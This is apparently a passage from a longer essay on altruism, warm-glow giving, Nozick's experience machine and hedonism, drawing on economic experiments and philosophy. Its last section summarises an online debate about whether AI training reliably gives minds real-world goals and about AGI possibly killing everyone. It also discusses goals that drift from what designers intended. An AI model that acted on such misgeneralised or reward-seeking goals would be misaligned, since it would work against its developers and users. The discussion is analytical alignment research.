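People who give to charity may want others to be better off, but they may also like being the one who gives. In 1989 the economist James Andreoni called this private benefit "warm glow", which can include relief from the guilt of giving too little. To tell the two motives apart, economists look at what donors do when money for the same cause comes from elsewhere. A donor who cares only about the result should treat another person's dollar as a perfect substitute for her own.

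Suppose a woman has $46 to divide between herself and books for a child whose home has burned down, and a foundation has already given $4 toward the books. Then suppose she has $6 less and the foundation gives $6 more, so she has $40 and the foundation gives $10. The total is still $50, so she can still keep $20 and leave the child with $30 of books. Three kinds of donor would respond differently to this change.

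| What the donor wants | Her gift when she has $46 | Her gift when she has $40 | Fall in her gift per dollar moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child to have $30 of books | $26 | $20 | $1.00 |
| To give away half of what she has | $23 | $20 | $0.50 |
| To give away 80% of what she has | $36.80 | $32 | $0.80 |

Economists call this fall "crowd-out", and it is complete when the donor's gift falls dollar for dollar. Only the donor in the top row cares how many books the child gets. But the donor who always gives away 80% has a crowd-out of 80%, so a researcher could easily mistake her for someone who cares mostly about the child. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie showed in *Why Do People Give?* (2017) that a single measurement of crowd-out is compatible with many different motives.

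They therefore measured crowd-out twice, once when the foundation had given little and once when it had given a lot. A donor who cares about both the child and the giving has less reason to add books when the child already has many, but she still enjoys giving, so her crowd-out should fall as the foundation gives more. A donor who cares only about the books should show complete crowd-out both times.

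Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues paired each of 85 University of Pittsburgh students with a different child whose home had suffered severe fire damage. The students could give money to buy books for the child, which the Red Cross would deliver. Nobody else was giving the child books. Each student made six decisions about how much to give, with different sums of money, and the researchers carried out one at random. The students gave $20.82 on average, about half of what they had.

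When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 at the student's expense, crowd-out was 94%, which was not statistically distinguishable from 100%. When it rose from $28 to $34, crowd-out was 77%. Correcting for students who gave everything or nothing, and so had no room to adjust, raises these figures to 97% and 82%. The evidence that crowd-out fell is moderate, since chance alone would produce such a drop about 7% of the time.

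The students also made decisions in which the foundation gave more but they still had the same $40 to start with. Each extra foundation dollar then reduced their own gifts by about 64 cents at the low level and 42 cents at the high level. Students who cared only about the act of giving would not have changed their gifts.

To estimate how much each motive mattered, the researchers assumed that a donor tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

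U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

*x* is the money she keeps, *G* is the total spent on the child's books, and *g* is her own gift. The weights α and β measure her concern for the books and for giving, respectively. Because of the logarithms, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. For the students as a group, the best estimates were α = 0.594 and β = 0.021, so warm glow made up only about 3% of their generosity. A donor with these weights would cut her gift by about $5.87 when $6 moved to the foundation at the low level, and by about $5.40 at the high level.

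When the researchers fitted the model to each student separately, 37 seemed to care only about the books, 8 only about giving, and 33 about both. They couldn't classify the other seven, most of whom always gave everything or nothing. Of the 78 classified students, 70 (90%) gave the books some weight. There is about a 0.82 probability that two of these 78 picked at random would agree about whether the books mattered, the same as for reality in Rowland's equal-pleasure comparison. The students varied more in how much weight they gave the books. The individual labels are rough, because six decisions are not many for estimating two weights.

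When choosing, students could still picture a child opening a parcel of books, and they could also give up their anonymity and receive an acknowledgement from the Red Cross. Someone who wanted only the pleasant thought of a child with new books would also show complete crowd-out, because the thought is the same whoever pays. The results suggest that most students cared more about the child's situation than about their own part in it, but a convincing false report about the child might have satisfied some of them just as well.

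### When the gift changes nothing

In *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, Crumpler and Grossman made it impossible for participants to change how much a charity received. Each participant picked a charity and received $10 to keep or donate. The experimenters guaranteed that the charity would get $10 in total, reducing their own contribution by a dollar for every dollar the participant donated. (In one of the six sessions, both amounts were $15.) A participant who cared only about the charity should have kept everything.

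Of the 102 participants whose answers to a later question showed they understood that the charity would gain nothing from their gift, 57% gave something, and the average gift was about 21% of the money. They must have given for some reason other than helping the charity, perhaps to feel generous.

Some participants may have given for other reasons. Each gift saved the experimenters money, so participants may have wanted to be kind to them or to do what they seemed to want. Confusion also pushes giving only upward, because nobody can give less than nothing. From the third session on, Crumpler and Grossman added a short quiz to the decision form to reinforce how the offer worked. Among participants who understood it, 77% gave before this change and 51% gave after it. Some of the earlier gifts may therefore have come from people who hadn't thought the offer through, but about half still gave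 despite the reminder.

In comparable experiments where the gifts did help a charity, people gave between 30% and 49% of their money on average. Crumpler and Grossman concluded that warm glow motivates a substantial part of giving, at least in the laboratory. That conclusion fits poorly with the 3% from Pittsburgh. If the charity's total is fixed, the Pittsburgh model implies that a donor should give β/(1 − α) of her money, or about 5%, but their participants gave four times as much.

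The two experiments gave more similar estimates of how many people have the motive. In Pittsburgh, 41 of the 78 classified students (53%) placed some weight on the act of giving, close to the 51% to 57% who gave in the other experiment when their gift made no difference. So about half of such students probably like giving for its own sake. How much they like it may depend on the cause, since a child who has just lost her home could draw more attention to the result of a gift than a name on a list of ten charities does.

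An earlier experiment is harder to reconcile with concern for results. Crumpler and Grossman describe how Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) started some participants with $18 and their charity with $2, and others with $15 and $5. When the researchers presented these as starting amounts, the charity's extra $3 did not reduce gifts. When they described the charity's money as a tax on the participant's original $20, the extra $3 reduced gifts by the full $3. The possible results were the same under both descriptions. Participants apparently kept track of their own contributions and gave little thought to how much the charity had.

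Even so, warm glow need not be only a feeling. A donor may want to actually give something up, and Nozick's machine would provide only the impression of doing so. Someone who wanted only the feeling should be glad to buy a cheap false memory of having donated, but none of these researchers offered participants one.

Donations outside the laboratory are even harder to interpret. The Pittsburgh estimates imply that once other people had given a child more than about $62, a student with $40 would add money only for the sake of giving. Large charities already receive far more than that, so a donor can care a great deal about a cause and still have almost no reason to send her own $20 except that she likes to give. This may be why studies of real donations find so little crowd-out. A 1991 review found that donations fell by between half a cent and 35 cents for each dollar of government spending,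 though many donors may not have known how much the government spent.

### Paying so that a stranger will not know

Some people give because they feel someone expects it. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) tested this with a dictator game, in which one player receives $10 and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who can't reject the decision or retaliate. After the players had decided, the researchers let them take $9 and leave instead, in which case the stranger would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game.

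Nobody should accept this offer if only the money matters, because a selfish player could stay and keep all $10, and a generous one could stay, keep $9 and give the stranger $1. Yet 20 of 61 players (33%) took the $9, including 17 of the 43 who had planned to give something.

The researchers also ran a private version of the game, in which any gift reached the stranger with a note calling it additional payment for the day's work, so the stranger would never know that anyone had made a choice. Only 1 of 24 players paid to leave this version. If players had been leaving to avoid a difficult decision, or because they thought the experimenters wanted them to, they should have left the private game about as often as the other one. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people give to meet a stranger's expectations, without caring much about the stranger's welfare.

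They illustrated the idea with a formula for how well off a player feels:

U = X − m − a|μ − m|

Here *X* is the money the player starts with, *m* is her gift, *μ* is what she thinks the stranger expects, and *a* is how much it bothers her to give more or less than that. Suppose she has $10, she thinks the stranger expects $5, and her *a* is 0.5. If she gives nothing, U is 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. If she gives $5, U is 5. If she leaves, she gets $9 and the stranger expects nothing, so U is 9 and she chooses to leave. On these assumptions, anyone with an *a* above 0.2 would rather take the $9.

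The formula explains why people left better than it explains why others stayed. A player who cares only about money and expectations gives only if her *a* is at least 1, and then she should leave unless she thinks the stranger expects a dollar or less. But 26 of the 43 players who planned to give turned down the $9 and let their gifts go through. At least some of them probably wanted the stranger to have the money.

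The private game gives better evidence of that wish, because 13 of its 24 players gave something to a stranger who could neither thank nor blame them, and none of the 13 paid to leave. They could still feel generous as they decided, and may have cared what the experimenters thought. The average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary game the researchers also ran, though chance could explain the difference. The players split almost evenly between giving and not giving, but with so few of them, the share of people who would give in private could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

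Even the players who left may have wanted something beyond their own experience. By paying a dollar, they made sure that a stranger would not be disappointed in them, even though neither could identify the other and the players would never have heard the stranger's opinion. They may have cared what another person really thought of them, just as Kagan's businessman wanted to be truly respected. Or they may have wanted to get rid of an uncomfortable thought. The experiment can't separate these two motives.

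Research on avoiding information points more towards discomfort as the motive. In some experiments, players could choose whether to learn how their decision would affect another person's payment. Many chose not to, and the players as a group behaved less fairly than when everyone knew the consequences. Some people would pay to remain ignorant. Others looked at the information only after they had decided, when it could no longer help the other person. Someone who mainly wanted the other person to do well would want to know before deciding.

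Dana and colleagues also recount a 1973 study in which a Black caller told white liberals and conservatives that he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime and needed someone to call a tow truck. The liberals were more likely than the conservatives to help if he got as far as asking, but they were also more likely to hang up before he could ask. This is a problem for the claim that people want the world to be a certain way, because a person who wanted stranded motorists to get help would have stayed on the line.

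### Providing for after one's death

People who leave bequests never experience the results, because they are dead when their heirs spend the money, but they may have enjoyed the thought of it for decades. Many estates are also poor evidence of what people wanted to happen after their deaths. People don't know how long they will live, so they keep savings in reserve and may die before spending them. Some use the prospect of an inheritance to keep their relatives attentive.

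Crowd-out applies to bequests too. Suppose a government borrows $1,000 for each family, gives it to the parents, and will later tax their children to repay it. A parent who cared only about how much each generation ended up with would save the $1,000, with interest, for the children. A parent who also enjoyed the act of leaving money would save less, because the money would only replace what the government took from the children. Crumpler and Grossman say their findings imply that bequests will not fully offset government debt. This is a large extrapolation from an experiment in which students divided $10 or $15 with a charity, since parents may care far more about what their children end up with than the students did about what the charity received.

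Life insurance that pays only on death avoids the problem of unspent savings. The buyer pays every year for a payout she won't live to see. She gets peace of mind while she is alive, but she would get just as much from a worthless policy she believed was valid. Researchers could ask buyers whether they would exchange their policy for a cheaper, worthless one if they would forget the exchange and feel equally secure. Refusals would suggest that they wanted their families to have the money, though this question would again be hypothetical. Counting wills and policies would not show how common this preference is, because wealth, taxes and family circumstances all affect who has them.

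### A perfect copy of a treasured object

Adults may have learned from philosophy, religion or films that real things matter more than imitations. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom (2008), in *Children Prefer Certain Individuals over Perfect Duplicates*, looked for a similar preference in young children. They used a conjuring trick to make a machine appear to copy any object exactly. The children were less willing to accept a copy of an object they were attached to than a copy of a favourite toy. They also often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than its copy, but did not show this preference for another kind of valuable object.

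As far as the children could tell, the copy would look and feel the same as the original, so a difference in sensation can't explain why they preferred the original. A general dislike of change is also a less likely explanation, because swapping the favourite toy would have been a change too, and the children minded it less. This comparison is similar to one that the reversed experience machine lacks, between replacing a friend and replacing a house, but it involves blankets and soft toys instead of friends.

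A child might still have doubted that the copy was perfect, because new blankets had never felt quite like her old one. She would also know which object was the copy, and could expect to miss the original at bedtime. People who enter Nozick's machine forget having entered, so they would not expect to miss reality once inside. The children were also far from unanimous, and they preferred originals more often for some objects than for others. Still, the experiment is good evidence that wanting one particular thing, rather than anything that seems identical to it, can develop early in life.

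### Choosing something other than happiness

Anonymous gifts are a small part of most people's lives, so the evidence would be broader if people also put other things ahead of happiness in ordinary decisions. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked 2,699 people about choices such as one between two otherwise nearly identical jobs. One paid $80,000 and allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the other paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only about six. Respondents said which option they thought they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life, though some answered only one question.

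The two answers matched 83% of the time. Expected happiness or satisfaction predicted people's choices better than anything else the researchers measured, which gives some support to the view that people mostly pursue good experiences. But the mismatches followed a pattern. The sense of purpose, control over their lives, family happiness and social status that people expected from an option also helped explain their choices, even after the researchers controlled for expected happiness. People were also more likely to choose the option with more money than to say it would make them happier.

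Choices and expected happiness matched least often in scenarios that students judged typical of the important decisions in their lives. This matters for the experience machine because entering it for life would be one of the most important decisions a person could make. Benjamin and colleagues also repeated the survey with some people weeks or months later to estimate how much careless or uncertain answers affected the results, and both main findings held up.

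The 83% measures how often people chose the option they expected to make them happier. It does not measure how often different people made the same choice, so it can't show how far they agreed about what mattered. The choices were also imaginary, which the researchers call a limitation, so the survey does not answer Smith's objection.

The choosers could also experience the results of their choices. Someone who takes a job for its sense of purpose expects to feel that purpose at work, and a father who puts his family's happiness first will usually be there to see it. The survey therefore counts against the idea that people always choose what they expect to make them happiest, but it doesn't show whether they want anything other than experiences of some kind. Of the four additional factors, family happiness is the best candidate for a non-sensory goal. A survey could test this by asking about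 a choice that would make the respondent's family happier after the respondent had lost all contact with them.

### Virtual worlds and AI companions

If many people were already leaving real friends for simulated ones, survey refusals would be weaker evidence that people prefer reality. The Second Life users De Brigard cites do make real choices, spending time and sometimes money in a virtual world. But they may find it meaningful without having given up anything they valued outside it. A user may have added an online friendship to those she already had, or given up an hour of television. De Brigard's example shows that people value some simulated experiences, but those same people could still refuse a machine that would replace everything else. It also can't show how widely others share their preferences, because people who spend much of their lives in virtual worlds chose to go there.

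AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners, are closer to Nozick's machine than Second Life is in one respect, because there is usually another person behind a Second Life character and nobody behind the chatbot. They are further from it in another, because users generally know what they are talking to and can take comfort in the conversation without any false belief about its source. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening shows that he prefers it to being alone, but not that he prefers it to a friend.

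Comparing heavy users with other people would not show whether companions draw people away from their friends, because people with few friends may be more likely to start using one. Researchers would need to follow people from before they began and record whether they later saw less of friends they could still have seen. Even that would not separate the appeal of the simulation from the effort that real friendships take. A more direct test would study people who learn that an online friend they believed to be human was a chatbot all along. If most of them carried on as before and felt they had lost nothing, the conversations had probably been all they wanted. If most felt they had lost a friend, even though they still had every message they had enjoyed, they had also wanted a person to be writing those messages.

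## Ruling out reward as the thing wanted

Pleasure can cause a desire without being what the desire is for. Someone who mourns an online friend that turned out to be a chatbot probably came to want a real friend because she enjoyed the messages. Hedonist explanations of why people refuse the experience machine often don't clearly separate the cause of a desire from its object.

Suppose Nora never cared about dogs until she began meeting a friendly stray on her way home. The meetings were pleasant, and after a year she loved him and took him in. Now he is ill. An operation would cure him, but she would have to pay for it and would worry for two weeks. Someone offers her a pill instead. It would give her all the pleasure she would have had from a healthy dog, make her believe he was well, and make her forget taking it. The dog would stay ill. Nora refuses the pill and pays for the operation.

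The pleasant meetings explain how Nora came to love the dog, but they do not show what she wants now. If she wanted only the pleasure, the pill would give her as much of it with less effort. Her refusal suggests that she wants the dog to be well, unless refusing brings her some pleasure or spares her some pain that is easy to overlook.

### What causes a desire and what it is for

Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, calls the two claims inferential hedonism and reinforcement hedonism. Inferential hedonism is the usual form of psychological hedonism. On this view, Nora wants a healthy dog only because she believes he will please her. Reinforcement hedonism holds that people can ultimately want anything, including a dog's welfare, but that such a desire lasts only because of its association with pleasure. Nozick's machine tests only inferential hedonism, because a person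 whose wish for reality grew out of pleasure, and still depends on it, could refuse to enter as firmly as anyone else.

Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* replies to Nozick by explaining how desires form. It takes from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton the idea that happiness strengthens the desires that led to it and unhappiness weakens them. It adds the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who pursue only their own happiness tend to miss it. Experience should therefore weaken a single-minded desire for happiness and strengthen desires for things like friendship. People also repeatedly find that deception ends in suffering, so they become attached to reality. The machine is a rare case in which deception would not end badly, and their experience has not prepared them for it.

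The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this argument depends on psychological hedonism, which the refusals seem to contradict. But Silverstein accepts that Nozick's example shows people care about more than their experiences. He says he would go on studying philosophy even if it stopped making him happy, though not indefinitely. He disputes the further step from what people want to what is good for them. If he is right about how desires form, we should expect people like Nora to exist.

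His account predicts that Nora's love would eventually fade if all the pleasure went out of her life with the dog. Decades of undiminished devotion without any pleasure would count against it. Garson's version is harder to refute, because he thinks that imagining a desire's fulfilment can also keep the desire alive. A monk, for example, may want sex all his life because he enjoys thinking about it. Garson says the theory would be undermined if some process in the brain both produced the pleasure and strengthened the desire, while the pleasure itself did nothing to strengthen it. Some researchers believe that dopamine works this way, though Garson considers the evidence inconclusive. Neither result would show that Nora wants pleasure, because both concern what keeps her love going.

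### When refusing is the more comfortable choice

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson proposed a different hedonist reply in *Unto Others* (1998), although they reject psychological hedonism. Lemos (2004) explains in *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine* that they thought none of the traditional philosophical arguments against it worked and offered an evolutionary argument instead.

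The university course handout *Altruism and hedonism* (2021) explains how a hedonist can account for people refusing the machine. Nozick had already dismissed the few moments of distress before entering, so the hedonist can point instead to the time before the decision, when the thought of abandoning one's real life is painful and the thought of continuing it is not. On this account, people refuse because refusing is more comfortable at that moment, even though entering would bring more pleasure later.

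The handout objects that people often accept something unpleasant for later pleasure, and that Sober and Wilson's reply turns hedonism into a theory about the present moment. A hedonist could answer that when people agree to a painful injection, the thought of staying healthy is already pleasant enough to outweigh their dread. By the same reasoning, the thought of a lifetime of bliss should also outweigh a great deal of dread. If it doesn't, the hedonist has to explain what makes the thought of the machine so unpleasant.

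Silverstein thinks people would feel this distress because they want more than artificial experiences. But the distress may not come from a goal. Someone can feel sick at the sight of a chocolate shaped like a cockroach without having any goal that concerns cockroaches, and the thought of the machine might repel people in the same way.

Nora's choice helps separate a desire for comfort from concern for the dog. The pill would end her worry about the dog almost at once, while refusing it would mean another two weeks of worry. A desire for comfort over the next few minutes would favour the pill. To explain a refusal, the hedonist has to say that only the instant of choosing matters, and that in that instant the thought of taking the pill feels worse than the thought of refusing it.

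Suppose Nora could first have a painless treatment that would make the thought of the pill pleasant. She should accept it if she only wants to avoid an unpleasant thought, but refuse it if she wants the dog to be well, because she knows she would take the pill afterwards. A hedonist might reply that the thought of the treatment must also have been unpleasant. But if the hedonist says the same about every further offer, whatever Nora chooses, no observation could count against hedonism.

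The handout's smaller deceptions would make useful experiments because they don't involve leaving the real world. In one, a parent's only child moves to Australia and never returns. Either he lives and sends postcards, or he dies and someone arranges for similar postcards to keep arriving. In another, a dying patient either never learns of the illness and dies peacefully some weeks later, or learns the truth and spends those weeks in fear. The parent's experiences would be the same either way, but the patient's would be much worse with the truth. If people would give something up for the child to be alive but would rather not know about the illness, the best explanation would be concern for the child, since a general dislike of illusions would apply to both cases.

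The handout also suggests that people distrust the machine because they have tried lesser versions of it, such as drugs and cakes. The pleasure these bring soon fades, so people learn to avoid easy gratification and then find respectable reasons for the aversion. If so, people with the worst experiences of such pleasures should be the most reluctant to enter the machine. This explains the postcards less well, because they aren't a new source of gratification for the parent.

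### Reasons that people cannot see in themselves

The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, whose earlier work appeared under the name Hewitt, argues in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?* (2010) that people may be unable to leave hedonistic reasons out of their answers. She argues that telling people practical worries are irrelevant isn't enough, because intuitions do not always respond to such instructions. Researchers have to add concrete details that would make the worries irrelevant, and people may then feel less negative about the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her work adds that people cannot see where their unreflective judgements come from, and that thinking harder may not reveal it.

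Researchers could test her proposal by describing Nora's pill in increasing detail, adding long trials, no side effects and plenty of money left for the rest of her life. If refusals fell towards zero, practical worries about Nora's future comfort would explain most of them. If they levelled off at, say, 60%, the remaining refusals would need another explanation. Existing surveys can't settle this because Weijers and Rowland changed other things along with the amount of detail.

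No such survey can test a looser version of her claim, that *some* hidden wish for pleasure lies behind every refusal. A critic could equally say that some hidden wish lies behind every decision to enter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sensibly calls it plausible that avoiding immediate discomfort explains part of the reaction, but speculative to give this motive a crucial role without evidence.

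The hidden origins of a desire are also causes, and may differ from what the person wants. Nora may never discover that she warmed to the dog because he resembled one in a favourite childhood book, but she could still want this dog himself to be well.

### How pleasure could train someone to refuse pleasure

A simple model from the study of learning shows how Nora's history could lead to her refusal. Suppose that each meeting with the healthy dog gives her 10 units of pleasure, and that she updates the value she attaches to his being well by the rule

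new value = old value + 0.2 × (pleasure received − old value)

The value starts at 0 and rises to 2 after one meeting, 3.6 after two, and about 8.9 after ten. It approaches 10 with many more meetings.

When Nora has to choose, she imagines each future and adds up the values she now attaches to what it contains. The operation leads to a healthy dog, worth 10, but she subtracts 2 for the money and worry, so it scores 8. The pill leaves the dog sick and Nora wrongly believing that he is well. Nothing in that future has acquired any value for her, so it scores 0. She would feel 10 units of pleasure after taking the pill, but that pleasure has not changed her values, because she has never taken the pill. Past pleasures shaped her values, and she applies those values to a future in which their usual connection with pleasure no longer holds.

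A different agent, human or machine, might choose whichever option it predicted would bring more pleasure. It would expect 8 units from the operation and 10 from the pill, so it would take the pill.

Nora could also have learned to value her own happiness. In every meeting, the dog was well and she felt happy, so she could not learn from experience which of the two mattered. If she tracks both and the rule adjusts their values equally, each value will end up at about 5.

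| How Nora chooses | Score for the operation | Score for the pill | Her choice | She would switch if the operation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By predicted pleasure | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 | Pill | She already prefers the pill |
| By the learned value of a healthy dog | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 | Operation | More than 10 |
| By the learned values of a healthy dog and of feeling happy | 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 | 5 | Operation | More than 5 |

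All three Noras have had the same pleasures from the same dog, so a history of reward does not determine whether a person ends up wanting the reward, the thing that came with it, or both. That depends on what she kept track of as she learned, and on whether she chooses by her present values or by how she expects to feel.

The same steps could lead a person to refuse Nozick's machine. Over years of experience, she comes to value real friends and doing things well, and discovering that she has been lied to makes deception unattractive to her. When she imagines the machine, she pictures someone alone in a tank who is wrong about almost everything, which scores badly by her present values. But life inside would score well while she lived it, because she would believe she had friends and achievements.

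An experiment with rats shows that an animal can pursue a learned goal that will make it feel bad. As Garson describes it, the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it feel sick hours later. The rat still sought out sugar water afterwards. When it tasted the water again, it felt sick at once and quickly lost interest. It had already associated the water with sickness, but it had to *feel* the nausea before it valued the water less. Similarly, a person who refuses the experience machine turns down something that would feel good.

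The rat only partly supports the model. It did not know the water would make it sick, so a defender of inferential hedonism can say it wanted pleasure and forecast badly. Garson accepts that this reading is possible. But someone who understands Nozick's story forecasts accurately and still refuses the machine.

Another explanation is that people try to maximise future pleasure but estimate it badly. They may picture a weeping family so vividly that it outweighs decades of vaguely imagined bliss. If so, helping them estimate more carefully should make them more willing to enter. Under the learned-value model, a better forecast alone would change little, and pleasant experience would change more. To test this, researchers could give one group a detailed and convincing account of life in the machine. A second group could spend many short periods in illusions they couldn't detect, then learn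 the truth while still remembering how much they had enjoyed them. If only the second group became more willing to enter, that would support the learned-value model.

Brain research gives a further reason to separate desire from pleasure. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an online essay, reports that "wanting" and "liking" have separate but overlapping pathways in the brain, and offers this as a reason why people would refuse a pleasure machine. Garson mentions Parkinson's patients who seem compelled to take more L-DOPA although they do not greatly enjoy it, so a desire can be much stronger than the pleasure it brings. But Garson knows of no well-documented case of a person who strongly wanted something and expected *no* pleasure from it. Such a case would decisively refute inferential hedonism. A compulsive desire for a drug is also weak evidence about whether people want reality, since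 its object may still be a sensation or relief.

### Where else the preference could come from

Learning from one's own pleasures is only one possible source, and several may work together. Some concern for others may be inborn. Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument, as Garson presents it, is that natural selection could have led parents to look after their children by giving them an ultimate desire for the child's welfare, or by giving them an ultimate desire for pleasure and making childcare pleasant. The first is more reliable, because it keeps working when childcare is miserable, and it should take no more energy. Stich replied that a belief in the pleasures of childcare might be so deeply rooted that no evidence could dislodge it. Garson answers that the hedonistic parent would still depend on an extra belief, which could fail to develop. The argument gives some reason to believe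 in parental altruism, but an inborn concern for one's children would not by itself produce a wish for true beliefs about physics.

People may also refuse because of what others would think of them. A researcher who models the brain as a reward-learning system recently hypothesized that people have an inborn reward for approval. They feel good when someone they are paying attention to is paying attention to them and seems pleased. The effect then spreads to situations where they only imagine the other person's reaction. This could explain why people take pride in following a norm when nobody is watching, and why saving for a car can feel good months before they buy it. Nora might refuse the pill because she imagines how her friends would react if they knew.

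Fewer people refused to enter the machine when Weijers's scenario put everyone's family and friends in machines too. Social approval could explain the drop, since entering would then seem normal, but so could loneliness. To separate the two, researchers could describe friends who stay in the real world but admire people who enter. The brain circuit behind the proposed reward is also still a conjecture. Even if approval did train the preference for reality, Nora might want to *be* someone her friends could admire, and simulated admiration would not give her that.

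Culture could instill the preference more directly, through religion, schooling and stories. Many people may have learned how to feel about Nozick's machine from *The Matrix*, a film in which a hero leaves a simulated world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the machines in the film have enslaved humanity, so viewers may be reacting to the loss of freedom, which Nozick's friendly aliens don't threaten.

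True beliefs are useful for almost any purpose, from finding food to choosing a partner, so people may come to want truth for itself after first wanting it as a means. John Stuart Mill, whom Silverstein quotes, thought this happens with money, which is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. A person who still wanted truth only as a means should lose interest in it once she accepted that the machine would meet all her needs.

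| Possible source | What would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| Learning from one's own pleasures and pains | People who have often enjoyed harmless illusions, and remember them, refuse less |
| Inborn social drives | New parents refuse a pill like Nora's before the child has given them any pleasure, while illusions about impersonal facts trouble them much less |
| Approval | Refusals fall when admired people approve of entering, and are rarer among people who care unusually little about approval, but secrecy makes little difference |
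| Culture | Refusals differ widely between societies with different stories about illusion, and children acquire the preference only after hearing those stories |
| The usefulness of true beliefs | People want the truth most where they could act on it, and care little where nothing can be done |

The predictions partly overlap. For example, a society that admires honesty teaches its children through approval, and those children may also find out for themselves that lies hurt.

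### What "no direct sensory reward" can still mean

Reward may still have helped form the wish not to be deceived for life, through the hurt of discovering lies or parents' praise for telling the truth. If "no direct sensory reward" meant that reward played no part at all, it would be very hard to show for any human goal, because every adult has had years of pleasures and pains that could have contributed.

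A more useful meaning concerns the link between the goal and the sensation. Sugar produces sweetness whenever someone eats it, so the sensation can train the desire directly. Being undeceived produces no sensation of its own, so whatever reward trained the wish not to be deceived must have come from related events, such as finding out about a lie. The route is indirect because the wish extends to deceptions that nobody could discover, which reward could not have taught case by case.

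What would satisfy such a goal determines whether it is non-sensory. A person who wants sweetness should be content with a perfect sweetener, however she came to like sweet things. Nora is not content with the pill, even though she learned to love the dog through pleasure. She may also feel good about being loyal to him, but that would explain her refusal only if she would accept the pill when it also gave her a false memory of being loyal.

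## Weighing what the preference shows about how minds acquire goals

Nora came to love a particular dog through ordinary experience, and AI researchers have debated almost the same example. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 post *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, AI about as broadly capable as people, would kill everyone. In the comments, one reader asked why developers could not copy whatever process leads people to care about the real world. In the discussion that followed, commenters offered the wish to stay out of an experience machine as possible evidence.

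### The child who grows up with a dog

The reader described three possible results of training a mind. Training might produce a mind that values only its own sensations. It might reliably produce a mind that values something in the world for itself, even if nobody could predict whether that would be dogs, diamonds or trees. Or it might reliably produce a mind that values the kind of thing its designers chose.

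The reader argued that AI researchers did not even know how to guarantee that a mind would value something in the world. Yet a child who grows up with a dog will very probably come to value that dog for its own sake. So some reliable process turns an untrained mind into one that cares about a specific thing, and that process may be simple enough to copy. The reader set aside the comparison between what people want and what natural selection favoured, such as having as many descendants as possible.

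Another commenter replied that everyone, including Yudkowsky, already agreed such a procedure was possible. The commenter instead asked whether human development made the problem look easier than researchers had thought, and considered it at least slight evidence that the problem was easier. To judge how strong that evidence was, the commenter wanted to know how closely people agree on how much particular things in the world matter, especially things with no simple sensory correlate. The commenter suggested the wish not to live in an experience machine as a promising example.

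Supporters of the argument from human development then made a broader case for studying people. They argued that natural selection explains how people came to be kind, but not how a child's brain produces kindness. A child's genes do not specify who her family will be, yet she usually comes to love them, and researchers could find out how. Whatever makes some people care about animals might also work in a far more capable mind, just as the principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes, which carry far more than any bird can.

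Critics doubted that such mechanisms would carry over. People are roughly equal in strength and need one another's cooperation, and they often treat much weaker creatures badly. Someone able to crush all opposition since childhood might never have learned to care about others. Supporters pointed to parents, pet owners and vegans, who care about far less powerful creatures.

They also found the differences between people encouraging. Picking the kindest person in a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection, because ten halvings reduce a thousand candidates to about one. If so little selection finds someone much kinder than average, designers might be able to strengthen the same traits further. This may be right, but it does not help show that ordinary development is reliable. Wider differences between people give designers more to work with, but they also mean that an ordinary upbringing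 produces the trait less reliably.

### Something real, or the thing intended

The dog example involves less control than it seems to. If the child's parents had bought a cat, she would probably have loved the cat. She inherits a readiness to become attached to companions, but which companion she loves depends on her surroundings. A designer who controlled both her inherited readiness and her surroundings might be able to choose what she came to love, so the argument has some force. But the designer would also have to make sure that she valued the dog itself rather than something that usually came with it.

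Contraception shows how two goals that usually go together can separate when circumstances change. In the past, sex usually led to children, and people wanted both. Once contraception let people have sex without children, many chose to. Their desire for sex had not changed, but it no longer reliably led to children.

Refusing the experience machine shows even less about what a person wants. An arsonist who wants to start real fires would refuse it as firmly as a firefighter who wants to put them out. If a training method gave a mind a goal about the outside world 95% of the time, but that goal was equally likely to be any of 20 things, the chance of getting the one its designers wanted would be under 5%.

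The two commenters also disagreed about how hard it would be to create a mind that cares about dogs. The commenter who had called the human case a small update thought that if researchers could create a mind that reliably made as many dogs as possible, they would have mostly solved alignment. The other suspected that getting a mind to care about real dogs was easier than getting it to maximise their number. Human attachment to dogs is no evidence about maximising, because people who love their dogs rarely try to make as many dogs as possible.

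### What natural selection might explain

A later discussion was about reinforcement learning, in which a system changes its behaviour in response to a numerical reward. People learn partly by reinforcement, and they care about many things besides reward. One side took this as evidence that reinforcement learners in general tend to do the same. A critic objected that natural selection could have favoured people who cared about the world and added whatever machinery this required. People might then care about the world even if most reinforcement learners wanted only reward.

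The disagreement can be put in terms of a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Let *C* be the fact that humans care about the real world. Let *W* be the hypothesis that reinforcement learners usually come to care about things other than reward, and let *R* be the hypothesis that they usually come to care about reward. Then

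odds of W against R after learning C = odds before × P(C given W) / P(C given R)

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is at most 1 / P(C given R). If there is a 0.8 probability that natural selection would have made humans care about the world even if *R* were true, the ratio is at most 1/0.8 = 1.25. Someone who began with even odds could then become at most 56% confident in *W*.

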